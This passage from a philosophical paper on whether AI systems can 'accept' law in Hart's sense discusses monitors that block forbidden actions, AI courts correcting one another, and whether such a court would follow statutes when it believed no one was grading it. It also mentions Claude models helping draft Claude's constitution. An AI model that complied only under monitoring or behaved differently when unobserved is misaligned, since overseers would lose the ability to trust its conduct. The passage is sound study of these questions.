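Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's standard is stricter than Hart's in one way. Hart's officials may accept the law out of long-term self-interest, and some would presumably stop if it no longer served that interest. But the standard may be too easy to meet in another way. A car fitted with a device that stops it at every red light, however late the driver is, keeps to the rule in all circumstances, yet neither the car nor its driver need accept the rule. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that an AI system's commitment could rest partly on a monitor that blocks forbidden actions, which seems rather like the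 device in the car. They could answer that the monitor is part of the system, much as a person's conscience is part of her. Even so, on Hart's account people who accept a rule also have a view about others who break it, and the car has no view about other cars that run red lights.

AI systems that corrected one another would come closer to meeting Hart's conditions. An AI appeal court might, for example, reverse lower courts, human or artificial, whenever they ignored a statute, and reconsider its own rulings when they pointed out that it had ignored one. The judges in the imaginary country kept the law going in this way after they had all stopped believing in it. To meet Hart's conditions, the AI court would also have to keep doing this when it had no reason to think that anyone was grading it.

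Some AI systems already have a small part in writing rules. Kolt notes that Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors to Claude's constitution, and that the models wrote first drafts of some of the text. People at Anthropic decided what to keep.
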